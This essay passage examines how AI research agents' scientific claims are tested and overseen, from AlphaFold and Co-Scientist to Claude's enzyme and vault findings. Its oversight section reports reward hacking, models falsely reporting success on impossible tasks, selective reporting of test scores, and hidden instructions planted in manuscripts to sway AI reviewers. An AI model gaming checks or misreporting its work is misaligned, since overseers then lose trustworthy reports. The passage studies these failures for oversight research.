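The HIV dispute had a similar form. The map showed a spike if the particle selection had worked and the template or an artefact if it had failed, and studying the map more closely couldn't settle which. Running the same software on pure noise helps because the right answer is known, as it was with the pulses. Collins's objection still partly applies, since real images contain uneven ice and contamination that simulated noise lacks.

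The philosopher Ian Hacking gave one reply in *Representing and Intervening* (1983). Electron microscopes show small dark bodies in blood platelets, and biologists wondered whether the microscope had created them. A fluorescence microscope, which relies on different physics, showed the same bodies in the same arrangement. Hacking thought it would be a preposterous coincidence if two unrelated processes produced identical artefacts.

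Hacking's argument supports the later HIV structures and explains why neutron measurements would have helped with the A-Lab's disputed materials. AI makes the argument harder to apply. Two laboratories might study a protein, one with X-rays and the other with electrons, but start from the same AlphaFold model. Where the data are weak, both could keep the same wrong loop from that model. The argument requires independence at every step from the sample to the conclusion, so the software has to differ as well as the physics.

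In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang examines how people learned to trust thermometers. Checking that mercury expands evenly as it warms seems to require a thermometer that is already reliable. Scientists began with the feeling of hot and cold, which was good enough to justify simple instruments. They then used those instruments to correct the feeling, for example when the same water felt warm to one hand and cool to the other. Each imperfect standard helped people build a better one, a process Chang calls epistemic iteration.

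In the 1840s, the chemist Victor Regnault compared thermometers without knowing the true temperature by checking whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed well. Comparing two halves of a cryo-EM dataset is a similar test. In both tests, disagreement reveals a problem, but measurements that share an error can still agree.

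Structural biology has progressed in the way Chang describes. AlphaFold was trained on crystal structures, its models fit the NMR data better than many deposited NMR structures did, and X-ray maps revealed errors in its side chains. In each case, new data could have shown whether the earlier standard was right, which pure noise can't do however many times the software iterates.

AlphaFold's success could make such corrections rarer. The extra experiments behind the 215 crystal structures supplied phases without a model, but Terwilliger and colleagues note that predictions may largely remove the need for such experiments. If so, laboratories will save work, but the PDB will gain fewer structures whose phases were determined without a prediction. Laboratories could estimate how many of AlphaFold's errors are entering the PDB if they kept measuring phases directly for a small random sample of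 new proteins.

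## Are AI research agents making claims faster than laboratories can test them?

AlphaFold makes one kind of prediction, and structural biologists have had years to learn when to trust it. An AI research agent plans and carries out several steps of research, such as reading papers, proposing hypotheses and analysing data. It might make a claim about a virus and then one about a liver drug, and each claim needs a different experiment to test it.

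### What scientists say about their backlogs

In September 2026, Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech published a survey of 637 scientists. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years towards later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown.

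The sampling error on these percentages is about four points either way, but the choice of respondents matters more. They came from online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI. Nearly half said they used AI tools intensively in their research, and only 7% said rarely or never. Scientists who get many ideas from AI are presumably also the most likely to have a growing backlog of untested ones. Respondents also judged their own backlogs, and nobody counted the hypotheses. The survey is reasonable evidence that many scientists who use AI feel this pressure, but weak evidence about how common it is in science as a whole.

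*Conjecture Machines*, an essay Google DeepMind published in July 2026, offers an explanation based on the philosopher Karl Popper's account of science, in which people propose ideas (conjecture) and then try to prove them wrong (refutation). The essay argues that agents have made conjectures easy to produce in large numbers, while refuting one still takes physical work and the cooperation of institutions. It concludes that the gap between proposing ideas and testing them is widening in most fields. Google DeepMind sells such agents and wants governments to pay for more laboratories, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Nenad Tomašev, whose paper made a similar forecast, also contributed to the essay, so the two are not independent.

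Scientists do some of the checking before any laboratory test. In the survey, 89% of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of that time checking its output, and 46% spend more than a quarter. Vivek Natarajan, one of the leaders of Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist agent, says in the essay that this work is hard to skip because a single invented claim on page 10 can ruin the whole result, and it may take an expert to notice it.

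In August 2026, Anthropic observed that most recent AI-enabled discoveries were in fields where checking is quick. In mathematics, for example, agents were solving several of the problems left by Paul Erdős every month. By contrast, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which covers 2025, describes the list of experimentally confirmed AI discoveries as still short. A correct idea in biology can't join that list until somebody has done the experiment, so the list would be short for a while even if agents' ideas were as good in biology as in mathematics.

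### Does it help to have more ideas?

Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, applies a rule from engineering called Amdahl's law. Speeding up one stage of a project can't save more time than that stage used to take:

new duration = (1 − share of time spent on the stage) + (share of time spent on the stage ÷ speed-up)

If reading and thinking up hypotheses take 5% of a project's time, and AI makes them 100 times faster, the project still takes about 95% as long as before (0.95 + 0.0005 = 0.9505).

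The calculation assumes that the remaining 95% stays the same. But laboratories spend much of that time testing ideas that turn out to be wrong, and choosing better ideas could save some of it. Annalisa Pawlosky, who works on Co-Scientist at Google, told the trade publication R&D World that the constraint was beginning to shift from running experiments to choosing which ones to run.

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 hypotheses, of which 50 are true, and a laboratory can test 20. If the laboratory picks at random, it should expect to test one true hypothesis. Now suppose the agent first screens its hypotheses, passing half of the true ones and 5% of the false ones. About 25 true and 48 false hypotheses would remain, and a random 20 of those would include about seven true ones, with no extra laboratory work. If the screen passed true and false hypotheses equally often, the laboratory should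 still expect to test only one true hypothesis.

Scientists have always had more ideas than they could test. A growing backlog therefore does little harm if the best ideas are tested first, but how well agents rank their ideas has been measured in only a few scattered cases. In the binder campaign, 49% of Claude's top-ranked designs bound their targets, compared with 27% of all its designs.

### Co-Scientist and an unpublished answer

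Co-Scientist directs subagents that propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. In 2024 José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, asked it how a family of superbugs spreads antibiotic resistance, a problem his team had spent most of a decade on. Within two days Co-Scientist returned five possible explanations. The first was the one his team had reached, that some superbugs acquire tails from viruses and use them to get into new host species.

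Penadés had not published the result, and he was surprised enough to ask Google whether it had access to his computer. It did not. The comparison was therefore close to a blind test, and the agent had not influenced his team's experiments. But an important part of the answer was already public, because in 2023 his group had published a paper showing that these genetic elements take the tails of viruses. The remaining step was to infer that tails from different viruses would let the elements enter different hosts.

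One match also can't show how often Co-Scientist is right. To measure that, somebody would have to give it many problems with known but unpublished answers and count the failures as well. Penadés thought the suggestion would have saved his team years if it had come at the start. It might have, but the team would then have had five explanations with no evidence for any of them, and would still have needed to do most of the experiments.

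In a second case the agent's proposal came before the experiment. Gary Peltz of Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, the scarring that leads to cirrhosis. He chose two candidates from his own reading, and Co-Scientist proposed three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of his drugs showed any benefit, while two of Co-Scientist's three blocked the fibrosis and helped the cells regenerate.

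This result is weak evidence about whether Peltz or the agent picks better drugs. If two of the five drugs work, three picked at random will include both 30% of the time. The result is more useful as evidence about the drugs themselves, since a laboratory found an effect that researchers can now follow up. But a drug that works on cells in a dish may fail to reach a patient's liver at a safe dose, or may do nothing about scars that have built up over many years. Stanford HAI counts Co-Scientist as "validated in three biomedical areas", but for fibrosis, the validation Google DeepMind describes is an effect on liver cells.

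### Three hypotheses from Kosmos

Google DeepMind chose which of Co-Scientist's cases to describe, whereas *When AI Does Science* (2025), an outside audit of Edison Scientific's agent Kosmos, included the agent's failures. The audit examined three of Kosmos's hypotheses in radiation biology. For each one, the auditors used existing public data, rather than irradiating new cells, to check whether genes picked at random would have done as well.

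That comparison matters because radiation changes the activity of many genes at once. A gene can easily correlate with the response even if it plays no special part in it, so correlation alone does little to identify the genes that do.

The first hypothesis was that cells with more active DNA repair genes would respond more strongly through p53, a protein that reacts to DNA damage. It failed because the correlation was weakly negative, and random sets of five genes did about as well. The second was that the activity of two genes, OGT and CDO1, would predict how strongly breast cancer cells respond to radiation. OGT correlated weakly, at 0.23, but CDO1 reached 0.70, which only about four in 1,000 random genes could match. The third was that a set of 12 genes would predict which prostate cancers would return after treatment. The set did somewhat better than guessing, but the effect was not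 unique to those genes.

The auditors judged one finding well supported, one uncertain and one false. Three hypotheses are too few to estimate a failure rate for Kosmos, but the audit required few resources and ruled out one claim before anyone tested it in a laboratory. The finding about CDO1 now needs an experiment. To learn whether the gene affects the response to radiation or is only correlated with it, researchers would have to change the gene's activity in living cells and then irradiate them.

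### A repeating pattern beside a known enzyme

Kosmos's hypotheses concerned genes that people had already studied. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its agents had found a new enzyme system. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) credits Claude with the discovery, "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues describe asking Claude to search a database of 1.9 billion clusters of similar proteins for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Constantin (2026), in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, reports that the agents worked for 21.5 hours over 949 sessions with no human input. They collected about 200,000 clusters of these enzymes, scored 3,564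 families of possible partner proteins and filed 19 reports for people to read.

One report concerned a known enzyme from jumbo phages, unusually large viruses that infect bacteria. While reading the raw DNA beside the enzyme's gene, an agent found a partner gene and a row of evenly spaced repeats, each about 200 DNA letters long. The team named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases.

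The layout resembles that of CRISPR, a bacterial immune system that biologists use to edit genes. In CRISPR, the sequences between repeats encode guides that direct an enzyme to particular DNA sequences. Anthropic's scientists found in the laboratory that ART's repeats produce a set of distinct short RNAs. According to Constantin, earlier published measurements of one phage show these RNAs reaching 8% of all its RNA within 15 minutes of infecting a cell, so the phage probably uses them. But the team had not shown that ART's enzyme is active or that it acts on these RNAs, and nobody knows what the system does.

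### Who knew about the repeats?

Some biologists objected that the system was not new, according to New York Times interviews summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026). Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had studied the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year. They had not published their work but had shared some of it with Claude while using the model to write code and draft manuscripts. Mestre worried that Anthropic had trained later models on this material. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, said that many people in the field knew about these systems.

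Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART. It also said it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its molecular biology team has no access to them. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), Mestre told CNN that the two findings were essentially the same, but he does not claim that Anthropic deliberately took his work and says he can't show that it did. He thinks the search more likely relied on more existing knowledge and human guidance than the word "autonomous" implies.

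Anthropic's statement about publications and Mestre's statement about his own notes could both be true. The training question is harder for outsiders to settle. Yoon and colleagues report that the transcripts show the agent recognising the repeats directly from the DNA, and they trace this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated sequences. This is good evidence of how the agent recognised the pattern once it was examining the DNA, but weaker evidence of why it singled out this enzyme from so many others, a step where earlier knowledge might have helped.

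Dated manuscripts and training records could show who was first, but no laboratory instrument can. The dispute doesn't cast doubt on the repeats themselves, which anyone with the sequence can check in minutes. If Mestre's team did find them independently, that is further evidence that the repeats exist.

Other biologists were more concerned about function. Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer at MIT and the Broad Institute, called the work intriguing and worth investigating. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota told CNN that the results "don't demonstrate gene editing or provide a mechanistic picture of exactly what's happening". Gustavo Sudre of King's College London thought the agent's use of its own judgment was a real change, but said most of the work is in turning an interesting pattern into useful knowledge.

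The history of CRISPR suggests how much work it can take to find out what a bacterial system does. Researchers in Japan reported CRISPR's odd repeats in 1987. In 2005, once databases held enough viral DNA, three groups noticed that the sequences between the repeats matched viruses. An experiment in 2007 showed that bacteria use the system to resist infection. Work on a more recent example went faster. In 2024, GEN, a biotechnology magazine, reported on another bacterial system with a reverse transcriptase, which Zhang's laboratory had identified four years earlier. Samuel Sternberg's laboratory found that the enzyme binds an RNA encoded next to its gene and copies it into DNA. The laboratory also found that phage infection increases the amount of this DNA and makes it double-stranded.

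Testing ART doesn't seem to require a new instrument. Biochemists could purify the enzyme, add the short RNAs and see whether any DNA appears. They could also remove the repeats from a phage and see whether it still infects bacteria as well as before. Either experiment might fail for technical reasons, so a failure would be weak evidence against the claim. The claim still needs months of work by skilled people, and the same search produced 18 other reports.

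### A shell of 96 chains

Six weeks after announcing ART, the same group at Anthropic published a study that went beyond a pattern in sequences to a structure people could see.

Vaults are hollow, barrel-shaped particles in the cells of humans and many other organisms. They are bigger than ribosomes, and a typical human cell may hold about 10,000 of them. Biologists first isolated them in 1986 and still don't know what they are for. Mice that lack parts of the vault can survive without them.

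The wall of a human vault particle is made of 78 copies of one protein. Bacteria and phages have related proteins, and biologists had proposed that these also form vault-like particles, but nobody had shown it. In *Prokaryotic homologs of the major vault protein form engineerable vault nanocapsules*, Athukoralage, Yoon and colleagues searched about 15 billion proteins and found relatives of the vault protein in 29 major groups of bacteria and four of archaea, another kind of single-celled organism.

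凤凰网's *Anthropic公布Claude生物学研究成果* (2026) reports that the team then screened 44 candidate proteins. They made the proteins by putting the genes into *E. coli*, then broke the cells open and passed the contents through a column that separates particles by size. Eight of the proteins formed vault particles, according to Athukoralage and colleagues (凤凰网 reports seven). The others may be unable to form vaults, or may only be unable to form them in *E. coli*.

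The most detailed structure is of L05, a phage protein. Cryo-EM showed that 96 copies form a closed shell, which is shorter and rounder than a human vault and holds about 25% more. This was a strong test because a sequence that merely resembles the human protein could have produced clumps, fragments or nothing, and any of those would have looked different in the microscope. The number 96 also had to be measured, since the human count would have suggested 78.

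The project took less than four months, partly because Claude sped up some of the work. Purifying vaults usually takes about three days. Claude suggested loading the contents of the broken cells straight onto the column, and with that change, getting from cells to a microscope sample took about 90 minutes. With guidance from the researchers, Claude also processed the microscope data and produced a first complete structure in 34 hours, although the final map took about another week.

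Claude also made mistakes. One of its plans for growing cells was faulty and delayed the project by two weeks. In an early analysis it skipped a standard step and produced a defective map, which the researchers noticed and corrected. A reader who saw only the finished map could not have known that an earlier one was wrong.

The summary of Anthropic's *Investigating vault particles with Claude* (2026) calls the result the first 3D structure of a "vault particle found in prokaryotic cells". The phrase is accurate because the researchers made the particles in engineered *E. coli*, which is a prokaryote, but it could suggest that they found vaults in nature. Nobody has yet shown that the phage or its natural host makes vaults.

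Cryo-electron tomography could check that. The L05 vault is about 54 nanometres long, so a whole one would fit inside a typical slice of frozen cell, and its shape should be easy to recognise. Researchers would first need the phage and a host it can infect. If vaults appeared during infection, the tomograms would also show where they were and perhaps what lay beside them, which could be the first useful hint about their purpose.

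### Pattern, structure and function

Reports about AI discoveries often use the word "found" for several kinds of claim that need different tests. The times below are very rough because each comes from only one or two of the cases.

| Claim | Test | Time taken | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a pattern in the data | Compare it with chance, and look for it in other data | 21.5 hours to search and report (ART) | Whether the pattern matters to the organism |
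| Certain molecules form a structure | Make them and image them | Under four months (vaults) | Whether the structure forms in nature |
| Something has a particular function | Remove it, change it or block it, and see what happens | 4 years for the related enzyme, 20 for CRISPR | Whether it does the same under other conditions |

Kosmos's claim about the gene CDO1 passed a test for a pattern, whereas Co-Scientist's two claims were about function. Penadés's team had already done the slow part of the work for one of those two claims.

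Biologists usually guess a new protein's function from its relatives, but this works poorly for vaults because nobody knows what the human version does. Athukoralage and colleagues hope to use bacterial vaults to learn about the human ones. Researchers have already worked out what several human immune proteins do by studying their bacterial relatives, which are easier to grow and alter. The usual experiment is to delete the gene and look for a defect, but a mouse that seems healthy without vaults is hard to interpret. The vaults may do nothing important, something else may take over their job, or a clean cage may never expose the mouse to the problem they solve.

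Testing a claim about a pattern or a structure can also lengthen the backlog. Before November 2026, biologists' one question about phage vaults was whether they existed. Now they can ask what each of eight particles does, whether it carries cargo and when its host makes it. The agents' 19 reports would raise a similar number of new questions if every pattern in them proved real. So even an accurate, faster search mostly adds questions about function, which are the slowest to answer.

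### How far can automated laboratories help?

The time needed to test a claim includes waiting in a queue, handling samples, running the instrument, analysing the data and waiting for cellular or chemical processes to finish. Automation can shorten some of these steps much more than others.

Analysis is the easiest step of testing to speed up. In an August test, Anthropic gave Claude the raw files from a contract laboratory's routine check on a chemical compound. The NMR measurement takes two or three minutes, and the other measurement, which separates the sample and weighs its molecules, takes about ten. Claude processed the two files in 23 and 19 minutes and agreed with the laboratory that the purity was about 96.4%. The laboratory's finished report arrived four days after the first measurement. Its staff needed only about two minutes of hands-on work for each NMR file, so most of the four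 days was probably spent waiting for someone to process the data.

Physical work is harder to automate. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that robots can still do only a fairly limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that anything involving animals is much harder. Robots suit procedures that stay the same while the sample changes, such as mixing powders or measuring whether proteins bind. Cell biology depends more on what Google DeepMind calls tacit knowledge, the skill of getting a cell line to grow, which people rarely write down. Claude's two-week delay in the vault project came from a plan for growing cells. Human scientists do all the bench work in Anthropic's own biology laboratory.

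Fast testing is also of limited use if the test is weak. The A-Lab ran hundreds of experiments in 17 days, but chemists then argued for months about what it had made.

Automated laboratories are also expensive. According to Google DeepMind, the US National Science Foundation has put $100 million into a national network of them, and Britain's Materials Innovation Factory cost £81 million. Google DeepMind expects the full build-out to cost more than any one institution can afford and suggests shared facilities, like those at the US national laboratories, where outside researchers apply for time. It also suggests renting out bench space and instrument time in existing public laboratories to people with computational predictions to test. This would not require robots. The company has its own laboratory at the Francis Crick Institute in London and pays some independent scientists to test hypotheses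 they develop with Co-Scientist.

When a claim needs only a narrow, standard test, paying for more measurements may be enough to keep up. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) announces a protein design competition with laboratory tests for more than 5,000 designs, several times as many as in the earlier binder campaign. That campaign allowed up to $10,000 of computing for each target, so predictions in this field are not always cheaper than tests. But there is no standard test for what a vault does, because researchers don't yet know what to measure.

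The last kind of delay is the time that living things and chemical reactions need. More equipment lets a laboratory test more claims at once, but each test takes as long as before. Suppose there are 1,000 claims to check, and each test requires cells to grow for eight weeks. A laboratory with room for ten tests at a time would need about 15 years, and one with room for all 1,000 would need eight weeks. But if answering a question takes three such experiments, each depending on the result of the one before, even the larger laboratory needs 24 weeks. Peltz's two drugs face a longer sequence of tests, in cells, then animals, then patients. Liver scars form over years, so it may take a long time to see whether a drug has helped.

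## How can an agent's claims be overseen before the experiment is done?

Long before a slow experiment ends, someone has to decide whether an agent's claim justifies a new project or a clinical trial. The agent may have made hundreds more claims in the meantime.

AI researchers call the general problem scalable oversight. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, quote two definitions. In 2016 the term meant training AI systems well with limited human supervision. A 2022 definition concerns supervising systems that may be better than their supervisors at the task. A laboratory can face both problems if it has more claims than its staff can read and some that no one on the staff can judge. Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of claims to become too much for people long before the claims become too difficult for them.

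In one proposed method, debate, two AI systems argue for and against a claim, and a person decides which has the better case. In another, recursive reward modelling, people train AI evaluators to help them judge work they couldn't judge alone. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) says it is too early to rank such methods for working agents, and Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a leading AI company using them in production.

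Debate in the laboratory is also limited by which experiments have been run. The theory of debate mostly assumes that people lack computing power, so an AI can work out an answer they can't. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that an AI's advantage is more likely to lie in facts about the world that people haven't learned. Two debaters could expose a bad inference about what the ART enzyme does, but neither can supply the result of an assay that nobody has run.

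### Rewarding the answer or the steps

Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task many times, a score rates each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In outcome supervision the score depends only on the final answer. In process supervision each step gets a score, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the total as a sum:

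outcome reward = 1 if the final answer is correct, otherwise 0

process reward = score for step 1 + score for step 2 + … + score for the last step

Suppose an agent analyses an experiment in five steps. In the second, it wrongly discards the samples that contradict its hypothesis, but its conclusion happens to be correct. Outcome supervision gives it full marks, while process supervision gives it four out of five and identifies the bad step. If all five steps are sound but the laboratory's measurement is wrong, the agent gets zero for the outcome and five out of five for the process.

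Process supervision has its own problem because someone or something has to score the steps. *VeriGate* (2026) explains that outcome rewards are hard to game when the final check is trustworthy, but they don't show which steps helped. Step scores usually come from another trained model, which can be biased and which an agent can learn to exploit. People can also check only some of the steps, such as every tenth one, a compromise that *The Critical Horizon* (2026) calls partial supervision.

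Most of the evidence for process supervision comes from mathematics and programming, where a single step is often clearly right or wrong. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewarded models only for judging whole solutions correctly, then tested whether they could find the first wrong step. The models improved less at finding errors in agents' work than in mathematics. An agent often fails because it gathered too little evidence or skipped a necessary action, such as running a control experiment, so no step it did take looks wrong.

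### Training on late or weak measurements

A laboratory that completes 20 tests a month can give an agent 240 scores a year, while a simulator or an AI judge can give it millions. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes feedback from biomedical tests as sparse, delayed and noisy, whereas checks in mathematics require almost no resources. Developers therefore have a strong reason to train agents on proxies such as simulators and AI judges, and the agents then learn to score well on those proxies.

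Developers might reward an agent for naming crystals that fit an eight-minute powder scan. For the oxide of manganese and iron, the ordered and disordered versions fit equally well. The agent would get the same score whichever it reported, so more training couldn't teach it to tell them apart. The disordered version is already known, so if the developers added a bonus for new materials, the agent would learn to report the ordered one, and its fits would still look excellent.

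Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute make a similar argument about human approval in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), which concerns agents that do AI safety research. Training removes the errors that reviewers notice, so those that remain are mostly ones reviewers miss. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors, of which reviewers can see 80. If training removes 90% of the visible errors and none of the others, 28 remain, and reviewers can see only eight of them. Reviewers would overestimate the improvement, because they would see errors fall by 90% when the total had fallen by 72%.

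Agents already seem to learn to satisfy the check. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which developers gave their models impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of runs. Both developers have since released newer models.

If an agent can influence the measurement, for instance by choosing the samples or changing the analysis code, its claims need a separate check that it cannot influence.

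### Checking the steps and the raw logs

Overseers can begin with the agent's own records, including its code, its commands and the runs it decided not to report. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, examined two open-source systems that carry out machine-learning research and write papers about it. Both systems favoured experiments that had scored well on the final test data, even when their earlier results were weak. They were in effect picking the best of several test scores, and readers of the finished article can't see that selection.

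Luo and colleagues then asked an AI auditor to tell flawed research from sound. It was right 51% of the time when it saw only the paper, and 74% when it also had the logs and code. If it was equally accurate on flawed and sound work, its likelihood ratio rose from about 1.04, which is almost no evidence, to 2.8, which is still weak evidence.

An overseer can also use logs to check whether a claim matches the work behind it. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines claim drift as an unresolved mismatch between a claim and its sources, code or experiments. It reports rates of 3.6% to 16.7% in the authors' own system, and higher rates in three others.

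A check on the steps can catch errors that a successful prediction hides. Chauhan (2026), in *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?*, gave an agent data from simulated worlds, most of which had slightly altered laws of physics. In one, gravity weakened with distance to the power of 2.3 instead of 2. Chauhan tested whether each law the agent reported could predict motion it hadn't seen, and separately whether it was the law that had produced the data. Twenty answers were in a form that the software could check:

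| | Right law | Wrong law |
|---|---|---|
| Good predictions | 4 | 6 |
| Poor predictions | 3 | 7 |

In one of these worlds, air resistance grew with speed to the power of 1.6. All five of the agent's answers predicted well, but only one had the right law. In one run, the agent estimated the power at about 1.54 but reported the familiar value of 1 because it was simpler. Its predictions still passed, but somebody reading the log could have seen that the agent had set its own evidence aside.

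The opposite happened with gravity, where the agent found the right power in four of five worlds but predicted well in only one, perhaps because small errors build up over many orbits. Chauhan had attempted only 23 of 60 planned trials, all with one agent, so the table shows that both kinds of failure occur but not how common they are.

Logs of an agent's work are often unavailable. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 24 systems, mostly for computing research, and found that 83% had released their code but only 38% had released the execution logs or random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices) needed to reproduce a run. Long logs are also hard to search. Ding and colleagues cite tests in which leading models identified the step where a group of agents had gone wrong only about 14% of the time. Even with a perfect log, a reviewer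 couldn't tell that the cells in the dish were contaminated.

### Testing agents on unpublished results

A laboratory that has finished an experiment but not published it can give an agent the question, hold back the answer, and immediately score the agent's response against a real measurement. CASP does this for protein structures, and Co-Scientist's match with Penadés's unpublished result amounted to a test with one question.

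The choice of questions matters because AI models rarely predict that an effect will be absent. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared hypotheses from 26 language models with those in scientists' own papers. The scientists predicted no effect in only 0.8% of the papers, and every model did so even less often. In 90.6% of the cases where the scientists predicted no effect, none of the models did.

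An agent that always predicts an effect will score 90% on a test where 90 of 100 questions come from experiments that found an effect, but only 50% if half the experiments found nothing. Laboratories are well placed to supply questions from experiments that found nothing, since they most often leave those experiments unpublished.

A model may already have seen an unpublished result, as a biologist in the dispute over ART feared. New data may also fit a law the model already knows. Chauhan points out that an agent shown a newly simulated orbit can recite Newton's law without learning anything from the data, which is why most of the simulated worlds had altered laws.

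The supply of questions is limited too. Once developers have seen the answers, they can train on them, so each result works only once as a blind test. The questions also come only from experiments that somebody chose to do, with an instrument that could answer them.

### A random audit of 1,000 claims

Suppose an agent files 1,000 claims, each with 90% confidence, and a laboratory can test 60. The laboratory freezes the list, tests 60 claims drawn at random, and finds that 48 hold. The success rate is 80%, with a 95% interval of about 68% to 88%.

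The agent is overconfident, because even the top of that interval is below 90%. If 90% of its claims were true, a random sample of 60 would contain 48 or fewer true ones only a little over 1% of the time. The best estimate is that about 200 of the 1,000 claims are false, twice as many as the agent's confidence implies. Until there is better evidence, people should treat its "90%" as roughly 80%.

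Suppose the agent had chosen the 60 claims itself. The laboratory would have learned the same amount about those 60 and very little about the other 940. Those 940 could all be false or all be true, so the overall success rate could be anywhere from 4.8% to 98.8%. The agent could mislead the laboratory without intending to, by submitting the claims that are easiest to test, which may also be the most likely to be true.

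The laboratory can bias the sample in the same way if it replaces claims that are too hard to test with easier ones. If ten of the 60 claims are too hard to test, it should report them as untested. If 40 of the remaining 50 hold, the success rate for the original 60 is between 67% and 83%, depending on how many of the ten untested claims hold.

Selecting claims at random doesn't correct for a test that passes some false ones. If the test passes every true claim and one in five false claims, a pass rate of 80% means that only 75% of the claims are true. The laboratory therefore also needs to run the test on claims it knows to be false, to measure how often they pass.

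An overall rate can also hide large differences between fields. If the 60 claims come equally from six fields, each field gets only ten tests. Eight successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 49% to 94%. Halving the width of that range takes about four times as many tests.

An audit is more useful if people decide beforehand what will happen if the result is bad. Bodkin and colleagues propose such a rule for AI companies. Independent auditors would select pieces of research and ask the responsible staff to explain them without AI help. If the staff couldn't, they would have to pause that work, and any release that depended on it, until they could. These audits would test people's understanding rather than the claims, but a laboratory could adopt the same kind of rule. For example, if an audit found an agent overconfident, the laboratory might no longer let any expensive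 project rest on that agent's word alone.

### Can other AI systems review the claims?

AI reviewers are fast enough to read everything an agent produces. Bao and colleagues tested how well AI reviewers' judgments match those of experts. For 121,640 preprints, they invited the authors to rate AI-generated hypotheses based on the puzzles in their own papers. The authors rated each hypothesis for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and whether they would pursue it, which produced 25,139 usable sets of ratings.

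Three AI judges rated hypotheses with the same instructions. None of their ratings had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings on any measure, so each judge accounted for at most about 12% of the variation in the scientists' ratings. The scientists gave weak ideas low scores, while the AI judges put nearly everything in the upper middle of the scale. Encouraging the AI judges to use extreme scores made little difference.

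The AI judges also favoured AI-generated hypotheses. On a nine-point scale for novelty, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them an average of 6.67, compared with 4.36 for the scientists' own hypotheses. Bao and colleagues found no support for that gap in the experts' ratings.

All three judges date from 2025, and newer models may do better. The scientists knew that the hypotheses came from AI, which may have affected their ratings. More importantly, nobody tested the hypotheses, so the study shows that AI judges disagree with experts but doesn't show which of them is right. Expert opinion is itself a proxy for how ideas turn out, and Ding and colleagues describe an earlier study in which AI-generated ideas rated as highly novel did not hold up when people carried them out.

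Bao and colleagues also trained a model on the scientists' ratings. In 67% of pairs of biology hypotheses, it picked the one that a scientist had rated as more probable. Reviewers of conference papers agree with one another about 61% of the time, though on a different task. Such a model may be a better first filter, but it will also learn the scientists' preferences, and the scientists were more willing to pursue ideas that resembled their own.

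A lenient reviewer is a particular problem when the agent is overconfident. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to have AI agents produce a machine-learning paper. Three failed, and the agents sometimes declared success despite obvious failures. The fourth produced a paper that was accepted by a conference for AI-written research. One of the paper's three AI reviewers gave it a "strong accept" and identified no significant weaknesses, while the human reviewer complained of limited scope and weak comparisons.

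Using several AI reviewers helps less if they all miss the same errors. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, asked 12 models from four companies to propose hypotheses that would extend published papers. For one set of papers, ten answers from a single model contained the equivalent of 2.9 distinct ideas, and ten answers from ten models contained only 3.6. The study didn't test the models as reviewers, but models that propose similar hypotheses may well overlook similar problems when they review.

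Authors can also manipulate AI reviewers, for example by hiding instructions in a manuscript as white text on a white background. Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI for Auto-Research* that automated reviews can be lenient and open to manipulation.

AI reviewers are more useful when they can look up the answer. For example, they can check whether a number in a paper matches the output file, or whether the agent left out a run. The auditor that improved from 51% to 74% was an AI reviewer with access to better evidence.

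### A register that waits for the instrument

A prediction register is a dated, unalterable record of claims made before the measurement that will test them. Bisht and colleagues propose a public register for AI-generated hypotheses, where an agent would have to record its hypotheses before starting any simulation or automated experiment. Clinical trials already have a similar rule. An agent's software could file each entry automatically, so omitting one would take a deliberate act.

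An entry has to be specific enough that an experiment could show it to be wrong. For the phage vaults, it might read: "The protein L05 forms closed shells about 54 nanometres long in the phage's natural host during infection. Confidence: 70%. Test: cryo-electron tomography of infected cells. The claim fails if 100 good tomograms contain no such shell." The entry should also name the version of the agent that made the claim.

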